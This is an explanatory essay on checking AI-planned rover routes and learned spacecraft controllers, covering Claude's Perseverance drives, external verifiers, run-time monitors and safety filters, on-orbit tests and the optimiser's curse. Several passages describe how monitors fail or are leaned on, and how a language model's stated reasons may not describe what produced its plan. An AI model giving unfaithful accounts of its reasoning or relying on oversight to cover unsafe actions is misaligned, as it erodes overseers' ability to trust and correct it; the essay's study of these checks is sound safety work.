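Human drivers have planned the routes of Mars rovers for 28 years, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They study the terrain and set fixed waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. A bad route can end a mission, as when the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

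For sols 1707 and 1709, the engineers gave Claude high-resolution images from HiRISE, a camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, along with data on the slope of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that they supplied information from their years of driving the rover. They worked in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and edit programs.

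Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features in the images, and joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints. It then criticised and revised the route. The result was a set of commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the Mars Exploration Rovers.

The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the commands would work with the flight software, while Anthropic describes a check of the rover's projected positions and of hazards along the way. The number of variables shows how much of the rover's condition the simulation tracks, but not how many kinds of ground the simulated rover drove over or how loose the sand was.

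The engineers also reviewed the route themselves. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed them the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided the route more finely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but the one it describes depended on the engineers having these pictures and understanding the route well enough to compare the two.

According to the caption of NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, the rover's drivers planned the first stretch of the second drive, on 10 December, using the rover's own images of the ground ahead. The statement in JPL's article that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong, at least for that drive.

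After these checks, the team sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. These distances were good but not exceptional. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had covered 411.7 metres in one sol the previous June.

### What the rover still decided

The uploaded waypoints did not fix every turn of the wheels. Perseverance has its own navigation software, ENav, which NASA describes as looking up to 15 metres ahead for hazards and choosing a path around them. It judges each wheel separately against the height of the ground and compares possible routes. Several people and programs therefore shared the decisions on 10 December:

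| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| The first stretch of the route | The rover's drivers |
| Waypoints for the rest | Claude, with the drivers' changes |
| Areas where the rover may steer itself | Human operators |
| The exact path inside those areas | ENav, during the drive |

JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows candidate paths fanning out in front of the rover, which keeps choosing among them as it moves. The rover's drivers use such animations after a drive to see why it took one path over another.

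Most of the mission's driving works like this. Maimone and colleagues say that the rover has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, although their breakdown by mode puts only 75 per cent of the distance in the mode where it steers around obstacles by itself. (Spirit and Opportunity managed about 5 per cent with an earlier version, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*.)

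A successful drive is therefore evidence about the whole system rather than Claude's waypoints alone. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a rock that a human driver would have avoided, ENav might have steered around it, and the distance driven would not have revealed the mistake.

### What the demonstration measured

The two drives showed that a language model can write a route that engineers accept after some changes and that the rover then completes, but two drives are too few to show how often this would work. If one route in ten led to a serious fault, two in a row would still succeed 81 per cent of the time.

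Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimates that the method will halve route-planning time and make journeys more consistent. Neither JPL nor Anthropic gives measured planning times or says whether the time estimate includes the hours spent reviewing and correcting the model's routes. They also don't compare Claude's routes with ones that human drivers drew for the same ground, so we don't know how close the routes came to the best available.

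Ten months later, on 12 October, Verma (2026), JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, wrote that the team was still "exploring the use of generative SI" to propose ways of steering the rover's navigation software along the many legs of a long route. She does not spell out "SI" and gives no results.

### Generate, check, return the errors, revise

Researchers use the same arrangement for planning problems in general. A language model writes a plan, and VAL or a similar program, such as the one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), checks it by simulation. If the plan fails, the errors go back to the model, which writes a new plan. The loop stops when a plan passes or the model reaches the attempt limit.

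Suppose a model has to plan the rover's afternoon, and the team requires a fixed plan that works even if the drive takes four hours. The model generates a plan to drive and then drill. A checker could return only that the plan is invalid, or it could report that drilling needs four hours, that only two remain after a four-hour drive, and that the short image would fit in that time.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, measured how much the fuller kind of reply helps. They had two small language models play 50 text-based games with at most four model calls per game. A validator checked the models' output in every case, and only its messages differed. Messages that gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for the other, compared with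 raw error messages. Without the alternatives, the models did hardly better than with the raw messages.

The checker then does some of the planning. In the afternoon example, a checker that lists every activity that fits has already solved most of the problem. A rover simulator can report that a wheel will slip too much, but it may not be able to list better routes.

Asking the model to check its own plan is not a good substitute for external verification. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which self-criticism could make planning worse and the measured gains came from a sound external verifier. Claude's revisions may have improved its route, but the reasons for sending the route to Mars were the simulation and the engineers' checks.

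Even an external check may add little to the success rate. *Soteria* (2026) tested language-model agents on simulated airline customer service, where they have to complete a request without breaking the airline's rules:

| Arrangement | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without a check | 44% success, 13 violations | 32% success, 27 violations |
| Plan checked before execution | 46% success, 10 violations | 32% success, 24 violations |
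| The same, with shorter sub-plans and a monitor during execution | 60% success, no violations | 62% success, no violations |

This test usually has 50 tasks, and on a set of that size the rise from 44 to 46 per cent is one task. With checked plans, GPT-5.4-mini completed 56 per cent of the requests, but rule violations reduced its success rate to 46 per cent. A customer can say things that no plan covers, and the agent then has to act without a checked step. A rover's route leaves fewer decisions unplanned, though ENav's choices are also outside the uploaded plan.

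Splitting the work into sub-plans shortened the typical plan from 11 states to 8, and 65 plans passed verification instead of 38. The shorter plans were easier for the verification program to check, as they would be for a human reader.

Checking a plan one step at a time can give worse results than not checking it. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), an external validator restricted several models to legal moves in a sliding-tile puzzle. None of them solved any puzzles, and all did worse than without the validator. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 legal moves on average but got only about six moves closer to the solution, and most of the models went in circles. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 ones, but checking that each move is legal still doesn't identify which one leads to the goal.

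### Why the author might not matter

The argument for this arrangement is that operators don't need to know how the planner found a route if it meets every requirement and the rover will follow it. Mathematicians treat proofs the same way, accepting one if every step is correct, no matter who wrote it or what the author was thinking. Checking a finished plan is also usually much easier than finding one.

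Checking each route before upload spares engineers the hardest part of understanding an opaque planner. They need to know only where the route goes, whereas trusting a policy in advance requires knowing what it will do in every state it may reach. Each new route needs its own check, which is practical on a mission whose team already reviews every plan before sending it.

The argument is complete only if the checks catch every fault that matters. Let $p$ be the share of a planner's proposals that are sound, and $e$ the probability that the checks let a faulty one through. If sound proposals always pass, the share of approved plans that are faulty is

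$$F = \frac{(1-p)\,e}{p + (1-p)\,e}.$$

If $e$ is zero, so is $F$, however bad the planner is. But suppose the checks miss one faulty plan in a hundred. Then about one approved plan in 900 is faulty if 90 per cent of the proposals are sound, and about one in 12 if only 10 per cent are. Trying again after each rejection doesn't lower this share, because every new attempt is another chance for a faulty plan to be approved.

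A team with imperfect checks therefore still needs to know how good its planner is, even if it doesn't need to know how the planner works. It can find out by recording how many proposals the checks reject and why. For the December drives, JPL and Anthropic report the final routes and some changes, but not how many earlier attempts failed.

Most developers use VAL to filter or repair a language model's plans, but *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes training a model with VAL's result as the reward. This should raise the share of plans that pass. The reward does not penalise faults that VAL cannot detect, so whether more plans would also work on a real machine depends on how much VAL's model of the domain leaves out.

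### What a passing plan can still get wrong

Perseverance's human drivers have misjudged terrain when assessing a route. More than a year before the AI-planned drives, they took the rover up Summerland Trail, a hill with an initial slope of 15 to 20 degrees. Maimone and colleagues write that the team had considered the hill simple to cross because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than expected, and many drives stopped with faults until the drivers found a firmer way up. A simulator with the same assumption about the soil would have passed the original route, whether a person or a language model had planned it.

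People also set the limits that a checker applies. When Perseverance landed, its navigation software limited tilt to 16 degrees. Verma reports that the team has since raised the rover's limit to 24 degrees, after thousands of simulations. A route across a 20-degree slope would have failed under the earlier limit but could now pass.

A valid plan may be a poor one. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) explicitly aims for any plan that reaches the goal and leaves finding the best one to future work. In the afternoon example, the loop would stop at the short image, which passes the check and earns 3 points, while a plan that includes reading the clock averages 6.3. For a rover's route, the team could measure this loss without understanding the model. They would run an ordinary route-finding program on the same slope map and see how much longer the model's route is than the shortest safe one.

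The plan can also solve the wrong problem. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes a formal description of the task, and a conventional planner tries to solve it. These steps repeat until the description is executable or the attempts run out. If a scientist asks for a picture of a rock in early light and the model leaves out the light, the planner can find a valid plan for a picture at noon, and none of these steps would detect the mistake. The researchers can also compare each description with a reference version, but a new request has none, so somebody who knows what the scientist wanted has to read the description.

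A reviewer may gradually stop looking closely, because the routes are usually fine and checking one doesn't require studying the ground the way drawing it does. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people too readily accepted specifications that allowed failure, even without a record of good results to reassure them. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, about half of JPL's robotic operations team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the mission replaced only 40 per cent of them. These losses make a time-saving tool more attractive and careful review harder to staff.

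No one has published a measurement of how well the rover's drivers catch faults in model-planned routes. JPL could measure this by adding a few routes with known faults to the ones drivers review and counting how many of the faults they catch. The result would give an estimate of $e$ for the human part of the check.

### The model's stated reasons

A reviewer who is short of time still needs to check the map, because the model's explanation may not describe what produced the route. A language model can write that it chose a corridor to avoid sand ripples, but that sentence is just another output of the same network. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* notes that a model's written reasoning can sound plausible and still contradict itself.

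Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*. They used a conventional search program to plan the route of a simulated lunar rover, and had a language model answer questions about it. The model could look up mission documents and run the planner again. If a user asked for a different order of drilling sites, for instance, it could report that the traverse would take 24.45 hours, over the 24-hour limit.

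With these tools, GPT-5.4's answers were faithful to the planner's output 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent with no tools or documents. Opus 4.8 reached 65.3 per cent with the full system and 23.4 per cent without it. Each model scored the other's answers, so the percentages depend partly on the judge.

Ho and colleagues could measure faithfulness because the search program left a record of its times, risks and alternatives. When a language model plans the route itself, there is no such record to compare with its stated reasons. A reviewer can still check whether those reasons are true. If the model says that a corridor is free of ripples, for example, the drivers can look at the ground-level pictures. Even a true claim may not be why the model chose the corridor. This doesn't matter for approving that day's route, but it would matter to a team that relied on the stated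 reason to predict the next one.

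## Run-time monitors for policies that cannot be read

A team can check a rover's route before upload because the route is complete before the rover moves, but a policy that reacts at every step produces no complete plan to check in advance. A satellite inspecting another satellite, for example, may choose a new thrust every few seconds from its latest position and speed, so the full sequence of thrusts exists only when the inspection is over. Engineers can try to prove properties of the neural network that chooses the thrusts, but those proofs usually cover only narrow regions of inputs.

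Engineers can also leave the network unverified and limit what it can do. A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a safety limit. The engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the replacement actions. Aerospace engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

### Simplex

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design, Simplex, in 2001. A high-performance controller normally runs the system and doesn't need to be verified. A backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. The monitor switches to the backup just before it would be too late for the backup to take over safely. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has a controller designed for that aircraft and a simpler backup based on the older 747.

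The same design would work for Horstmann and Zilberstein's rover on the slope, whose 1,500-entry optimal policy may accept a small risk of getting back late and losing 10,000 points. The backup controller drives the rover back to the middle. The monitor must be given the longest time each action can take and the longest drive back from each of the seven positions. Before every action, it calculates how much time would be left if the action took its longest time. If that is not enough for the drive back, the rover returns at once.

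An operator can read this rule in a minute, and it keeps the rover on time whatever the table's 1,500 entries contain, although a rover with a scrambled table would collect little data. The policy can therefore stay opaque while the part that matters for safety is readable and verified.

The rule also lowers expected performance. If one more 100-point experiment carries a 0.5 per cent risk of being late, the optimal policy runs it for an average gain of 50 points, but the monitor blocks it.

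### Safe now and safe later

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, write the Simplex rule in roughly this form:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } \phi(s,u_{\text{policy}}) \in S_h,\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\phi(s,u)$ is the predicted state after the action $u$, and $S_h$ is the set of states from which the system can remain safe. Most of the difficulty is in finding $S_h$, because a system can obey every limit now but have no way to obey them later.

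Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, simulate a 12-kilogram spacecraft with 1-newton thrusters, which can brake at $a$ = 1/12 metre per second squared. At a speed of $v$ metres per second it needs $v^2/2a = 6v^2$ metres to stop. Suppose it must stay at least 10 metres from the spacecraft it is inspecting, and let $d$ be the distance left before it reaches that limit. (The example ignores orbital motion, which matters little over a few seconds.)

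If the spacecraft approaches at 2 metres per second with 10 metres left, it is safe for the next second whatever it does. But it needs 24 metres to stop, so it will cross the limit even with full braking. The states that are safe in the longer run are those with $d \ge 6v^2$. From any state in this set, the spacecraft can act so that it stays in the set. Engineers call such a set control invariant. Hamilton and colleagues' definition is weaker because it requires only that some action keep the next state within the limits, and the spacecraft in this example meets that requirement. One of their methods of finding the set is stricter because it predicts what the backup would do over the whole period.

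They distinguish two kinds of monitor by how they represent the set. An explicit monitor uses a formula that engineers derive in advance, such as $d \ge 6v^2$. An implicit monitor simulates the backup controller from the predicted state and checks that it never breaks a limit. The implicit kind is easier to build because nobody has to find a formula, and for a complicated system the only formula engineers can find may be too cautious. However, running the simulation repeatedly takes more computation.

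How often the monitor runs also affects performance. When coasting at 1 metre per second, the spacecraft needs 6 metres to stop. A monitor that checks once a second has to start braking when less than 7 metres are left, because the spacecraft will be a metre closer at the next check. If the monitor checks every ten seconds, this threshold rises to 16 metres.

### Changing the command as little as possible

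Simplex hands control to the backup completely, even if a slightly gentler thrust would have been enough. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. Dunlap and colleagues use a filter of this kind, based on a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. In its simplest form, the condition on the command $u$ is

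$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The safety margin $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. It can therefore fall no faster than $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. If the system starts on the boundary, where $h = 0$, the margin may not shrink at all.

At every step the filter solves

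$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

A small onboard computer can do this quickly if the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as thrust does.

For the approaching spacecraft, the obvious choice of $h$ is the remaining distance $d$. But $d$ changes at the rate $-v$ whatever the thrusters do at that moment, so the condition would place no limit on the command. The filter needs a function that includes the speed, and the distance left after an emergency stop is one:

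$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v\,u}{a}.$$

Here $u$ is the acceleration towards the other spacecraft, so a negative $u$ means braking. Putting this into the condition and solving for $u$ gives

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 1 metre per second, with $\alpha$ = 0.1 per second, the limits are as follows:

| Distance left, $d$ | Margin, $h$ | Strongest forward command the filter accepts |
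|---|---|---|
| 26 m or more | 20 m or more | Full thrust forwards |
| 20 m | 14 m | 40 per cent thrust forwards |
| 16 m | 10 m | Coasting |
| 11 m | 5 m | Braking at half thrust |
| 6 m | 0 m | Braking at full thrust |

If the policy commands coasting with 20 metres left, the filter changes nothing. If it commands full thrust at that distance, the filter reduces the thrust to 40 per cent. With 11 metres left, the filter replaces a command to coast with half braking.

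Engineers choose $\alpha$ to set how early the filter intervenes. At $\alpha$ = 1, the spacecraft may coast until 7 metres are left and then has to brake hard, much as it would under Simplex. At $\alpha$ = 0.1, it brakes sooner and more smoothly, but takes longer to get close.

A real spacecraft has several limits at once. Dunlap and colleagues impose nine, on position, speed, orientation, temperature and power, and the filter has to find one command that meets them all. Such a command may not exist, even if there is a separate proof for each limit. For instance, a spacecraft with a low battery may need to turn its panels towards the Sun while an overheated part needs shade. The researchers therefore let the filter break chosen limits in a conflict, by an amount called slack, and add a penalty for the slack to the quantity that the filter minimizes. (They write that a limit that must never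 be broken should have a penalty weight of zero. In their printed formula, that would mean no penalty for breaking it, so they presumably mean that the limit has no slack.)

### Where the guarantee stops

A monitor's guarantee, like any other proof, depends on the accuracy of its model. If a worn thruster gives half its normal force, the spacecraft needs 12 metres instead of 6 to stop from 1 metre per second. A monitor that starts full braking 6 metres before the limit will therefore stop the spacecraft 6 metres past it. A faulty distance sensor can cause a similar overrun, and if the policy and the monitor share that sensor, both will use the wrong distance.

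A run-time monitor must also have a safe backup to switch to. A rover can usually stop, but a spacecraft on a flyby cannot. A spacecraft near another satellite can stop relative to it, but only for a while. Under the equations of motion that Dunlap and colleagues use, a spacecraft that stops 100 metres directly above the satellite and shuts down its engines will be about 250 metres above it 17 minutes later. That drift is harmless, but the backup must be a manoeuvre that ends in a safe orbit, and engineers must verify the whole manoeuvre.

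A monitor that is too cautious is also dangerous. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of pilots and reports that frequent false alarms lead them to switch off critical warning systems. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly intervenes in one check out of a thousand would interrupt a spacecraft about 86 times a day. Its operators might well disable it and lose its protection.

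### Inspection, docking and observation in simulation

In Dunlap and colleagues' inspection task, the network controls the movement and orientation of a spacecraft as it views points on the surface of another. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error. The spacecraft broke a safety limit less than 5 per cent of the time without the filter and about 0.2 per cent of the time with it.

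Over a day of continuous operation, 5 per cent is 72 minutes and 0.2 per cent is about three. Whether three minutes matter depends on which of the nine limits is exceeded, and a single percentage for all nine does not show that. A component can survive being slightly too warm for three minutes, but a collision takes only an instant.

The remaining violations also show that a filter with a mathematical guarantee can still fail in practice. The barrier condition assumes that the command can change continuously, but a computer holds each command for a fixed interval. The slack also allows some limits to be exceeded. Either could account for the 0.2 per cent. The researchers also ran the filter more often than the network, which shortens the interval without adding to the network's computation.

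Observation scheduling needs a different kind of monitor. A satellite that photographs the Earth may choose every few minutes whether to take a picture, charge its battery, transmit data or slow its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it. There is no measure of distance between these choices, so a monitor can't replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one. Engineers can instead remove the unsafe choices before the policy picks one, which Hamilton and colleagues call preemptive shielding. Andrew Harris and Hanspeter Schaub proposed such a shield for spacecraft operations in 2020.

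Suppose the battery is at 50 per cent and must never fall below 30. Taking a picture uses 15 percentage points of charge, and the satellite is about to enter the Earth's shadow, where it will use another 10. Taking a picture now would leave the battery at 25 per cent, so the shield removes that option. The network then chooses the most valuable remaining option. As with Simplex, an operator can read the shield's arithmetic without knowing why the network ranks one target above another.

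Reported gains from any of these methods deserve some suspicion. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning using the original code, they found that some comparisons were unfair. In some cases only the new method had easier starting conditions, and in others the researchers had tuned their own method but left the rival at its default settings. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

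### Policies that lean on the monitor

To make a policy safe in flight, an engineer may train it with the monitor already switched on. This prevents crashes during training, which matters if the training uses real hardware. But the policy then never learns from the consequences of its worst actions. A spacecraft trained with the braking filter can learn to fly towards its target at full thrust every time, because the filter always brakes for it. The combined system behaves well, but the policy would crash the spacecraft if the filter were removed.

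Hamilton and colleagues tested for this in 880 training runs on simulated control tasks that included spacecraft docking. They compared Simplex with filters, and explicit monitors with implicit ones. They also varied whether the policy received a penalty for unsafe behaviour and whether it was shown the action the monitor had substituted for its own. Each combination had ten runs with different random starting points, because a single good run in this field may be luck. They evaluated every finished policy 100 times, with the monitor and without it.

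They conclude that training with a monitor "always runs the risk of forming dependence". Dependence did not form in every run, so a team has to test its own policy. Explicit Simplex monitors were the best for learning. Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour benefited more from a monitor than algorithms that also learn from other behaviour. They also found that no monitor could replace a well-designed reward.

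A policy that relies on its monitor weakens one of two layers of protection. Suppose a careful policy proposes something dangerous in one situation out of a hundred, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in a thousand. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through in one situation out of 100,000. A policy that relies on the monitor might propose something dangerous half the time, which would raise the rate to one in 2,000 because the same monitor would have 50 times as many dangerous actions to catch.

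Engineers can check whether the policy depends on the monitor by running it in a simulator with the monitor off. In flight, they can count how often the monitor intervenes. A rising count may mean that the policy has encountered conditions it was not trained for, even if the system has stayed within every limit so far.

### Learned control in orbit

Testing in space is expensive. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a mistake there can cause a collision whose debris causes more collisions, and that no laboratory can fully reproduce conditions in space. Teams have therefore started with small, slow or short tests.

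Some of the first tests took place inside the International Space Station on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies using fans. In May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory steered it with a network trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers at Stanford used their network only to produce a first version of a path, which a conventional optimization program then corrected until it met the constraints. A bad first version would slow the program down but would not make the final path unsafe, and in some tests good ones cut the number of steps the program needed by half or more.

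On 30 October 2025, a University of Würzburg team used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to turn InnoCube, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, to a chosen orientation. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later ran a similar test. According to AFRL (2026), engineers sent a trained network to a small satellite, and within one orbit, or about an hour and a half, it pointed the satellite at its target and avoided hazardous orientations without human intervention.

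That flight carried two kinds of monitor. Guardrails compare the satellite's state and the network's commands with fixed limits, like the filters described above. A watchdog checks for situations that engineers have not verified and is meant to switch to a backup system when it finds one. The distinction is useful because a satellite can be within every limit and still be in a situation where nobody knows how the network will behave.

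However, both monitors ran in shadow mode, recording what they would have done without any control over the satellite. The flight therefore shows that a learned policy can point a satellite for one orbit, and it gave the engineers data on the monitors, but it did not test a learned policy under a monitor that could intervene. In this respect the laboratory's simulations are still ahead of its flights. AFRL does not report how often the monitors would have stepped in. The satellite's main protection was the testing before launch, along with whatever conventional safeguards it had.

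Shadow mode also can't show whether the backup would have saved the satellite, only when the monitor would have taken over. When a new controller runs in shadow mode, the old one still controls the spacecraft, so the new one never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. A policy trained to copy another has the same weakness when its training data come only from the original. A short run without a dangerous decision is also weak evidence that a longer run would have none.

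Advanced Space reports that a neural network on board CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft orbiting the Moon, designed a manoeuvre and that a separate program, called Safety Check, then validated it. The first attempt had failed, which gave the engineers an unplanned test of how the software handles errors. A manoeuvre is a short but finished plan, so this arrangement is closer to checking routes before upload than to Simplex, although here the spacecraft did the checking itself, without waiting for Earth.

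Companies from outside the space industry have also begun to fly such software. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports a test in low Earth orbit involving Shield AI, which is known for software that flies uncrewed aircraft.

### AstroForge's Solo

The most ambitious announcement so far comes from AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids. On 22 September 2026 it published a post about Solo, its system for flying a spacecraft without ground control. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026), which quotes the post, reports that Solo will first run in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2, then take charge of another mission, Autonomy-1, in 2027. The company says that after separating from its rocket, Autonomy-1 will complete the whole mission "without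 a single command from the ground".

Neither step seems to have happened yet. DeepSpace-2 was to share a launch with IM-3, a lunar lander built by Intuitive Machines. Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* gives March or April 2027 as the target for IM-3. In November 2026, Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* reported the same target. Unless AstroForge has found another rocket, Solo has not flown even in shadow mode. If the company also keeps to 2027 for Autonomy-1, it will have at most nine months between the two flights to learn from the first.

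After a serious fault, most spacecraft enter safe mode, point their solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. Safe mode is an excellent backup for a Simplex design because it is simple and engineers have used it for decades, but somebody on Earth has to end it. A ground team also had to return Perseverance's planner to service after its anomalies. If Autonomy-1 is to finish its mission without any commands, its software has to diagnose such faults and resume work alone, which is much harder to verify than waiting.

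AstroForge lost contact with its previous spacecraft, Odin, soon after launch in February 2025, so it has reason to want one that can operate without radio contact.

In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, published in October 2025, before the announcement of Solo, Gialich counts flight software as successful if it keeps the spacecraft within its thermal and power limits, copes with hardware failures, and gives operators clear information they can act on. A monitor can enforce the thermal and power limits, but people will still need clear information after they stop sending commands. If Autonomy-1 fails, its engineers and anybody asked to approve a second mission will have to work out from the data why the software acted as it did.

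### What assurance documents ask for

No single set of rules covers learned control, and the main documents differ in status. Engineers refer most often to four documents, which come from the European space standards body (ECSS), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a joint committee of two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE.

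| Document | Status in November 2026 | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS machine-learning handbook | Published in 2024 as guidance, not as a requirement | Sound data and training, and testing suited to learned software |
| EASA's guidance on machine learning | Concept papers, not binding rules | A documented training process, explanations for the people involved, and extra protection where explanation falls short |
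| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 as a strategy, not a rule | Gradual introduction, with different treatment for software that stops learning before flight and software that continues |
| SAE and EUROCAE joint standard | Still in development | A development process with independent verification |

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that the aviation documents and the research on run-time assurance agree on one pattern, in which engineers place the learned component behind an independently designed monitor, hold the component to fixed limits and keep a human supervisor who can override it. They add that a network's own confidence cannot replace the monitor, because a network can assign high confidence to wrong outputs in unfamiliar conditions, where a check matters most.

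The researchers work for MSBAI, a company that sells a system built on this pattern, and their summary simplifies the documents. EASA puts at least as much weight on how engineers collect data and train the network as on monitoring it afterwards. It also asks for explanations, which a monitor does not provide. By this EASA means information suited to a particular person, such as why the system has just advised a pilot to turn, which is a weaker requirement than making the whole policy readable to the pilot.

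Engineers may use formal proof as one kind of evidence, but a rule that required complete proofs of large networks would at present exclude nearly all of them. A monitor, however, is small enough to prove correct. ASTM International, another standards body, published a standard for run-time assurance of uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021, so monitors already have a published standard, while the joint standard for the learned component is unfinished.

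Even the finished documents may not cover the policies in this section. EASA's 2024 concept paper postpones guidance on reinforcement learning, which engineers used to train the networks on Astrobee, InnoCube and the Air Force satellite. The FAA licenses launches and re-entries, but its roadmap is for aviation, so it does not cover how AstroForge should verify software that will fly a probe in deep space. For now, the company and its customers have to decide how much evidence is enough.

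## When understanding is worth lost performance

A team that must decide for itself how much evidence is enough must also decide how much expected performance it would give up for a plan its people understand. One reason to give understanding and expected performance equal weight is that estimates of performance come from a model that may be wrong, and optimisation tends to favour plans whose performance the model overestimates. People who understand a plan may catch such errors in advance or find the cause of a failure afterwards, and they can answer for the decision to use it.

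### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and choosing the top one selects for both.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. If $i^*$ has the highest estimate and $i'$ is truly the best, then

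$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the second because no estimate is higher than that of $i^*$. The estimates are unbiased, so the last difference averages zero, and the first difference, which is the disappointment, averages at least zero.

With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With ten options it is 1.54. It shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they replaced figures that had come from a faulty simulation. The table shows some of their results for three options, with gaps and disappointment in standard deviations:

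| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment as first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The curse can affect an optimal policy more than a fixed plan, because the Bellman equation takes a maximum in every state. Suppose a rover is equally likely to be in any of 100 states at each step, whatever it did before, and that three actions are equally good in all of them. The estimated reward of each action in each state has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The policy uses the action with the highest estimate in every state, so the model overstates its reward by 0.85 points per step, or 8.5 points over ten steps. A fixed plan uses the same action in all 100 states at a given step, so the errors largely cancel and the model overstates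 its reward by only 0.85 points over the ten steps. The model therefore rates the policy nearly 8 points higher than the plan, although both earn the same actual reward.

Real errors are rarely independent. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen estimate is too high three times in four. If the options share the same error, it is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. A rover's plans share many errors, since a wrong figure for a drive affects every plan that begins with it. Sharing errors reduces the optimizer's curse but doesn't correct the model.

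The curse also doesn't show that another option would have been better. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest estimate is still the best guess. The ranking should change when some estimates are much less certain than others. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". (*The optimizer's curse* (2026) recalls a separate paper, published a year after theirs, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.) If earlier activities were worth $m$ points on average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the estimate has an error of $\sigma$, the adjusted value is

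$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v - m).$$

Suppose past activities averaged 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Drilling an unfamiliar kind of rock is estimated at 10 points, with an error of 6, and the panorama at 6 points, with an error of 1. The estimate for drilling falls to 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5, and the estimate for the panorama falls to 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8, so the panorama is now the better choice.

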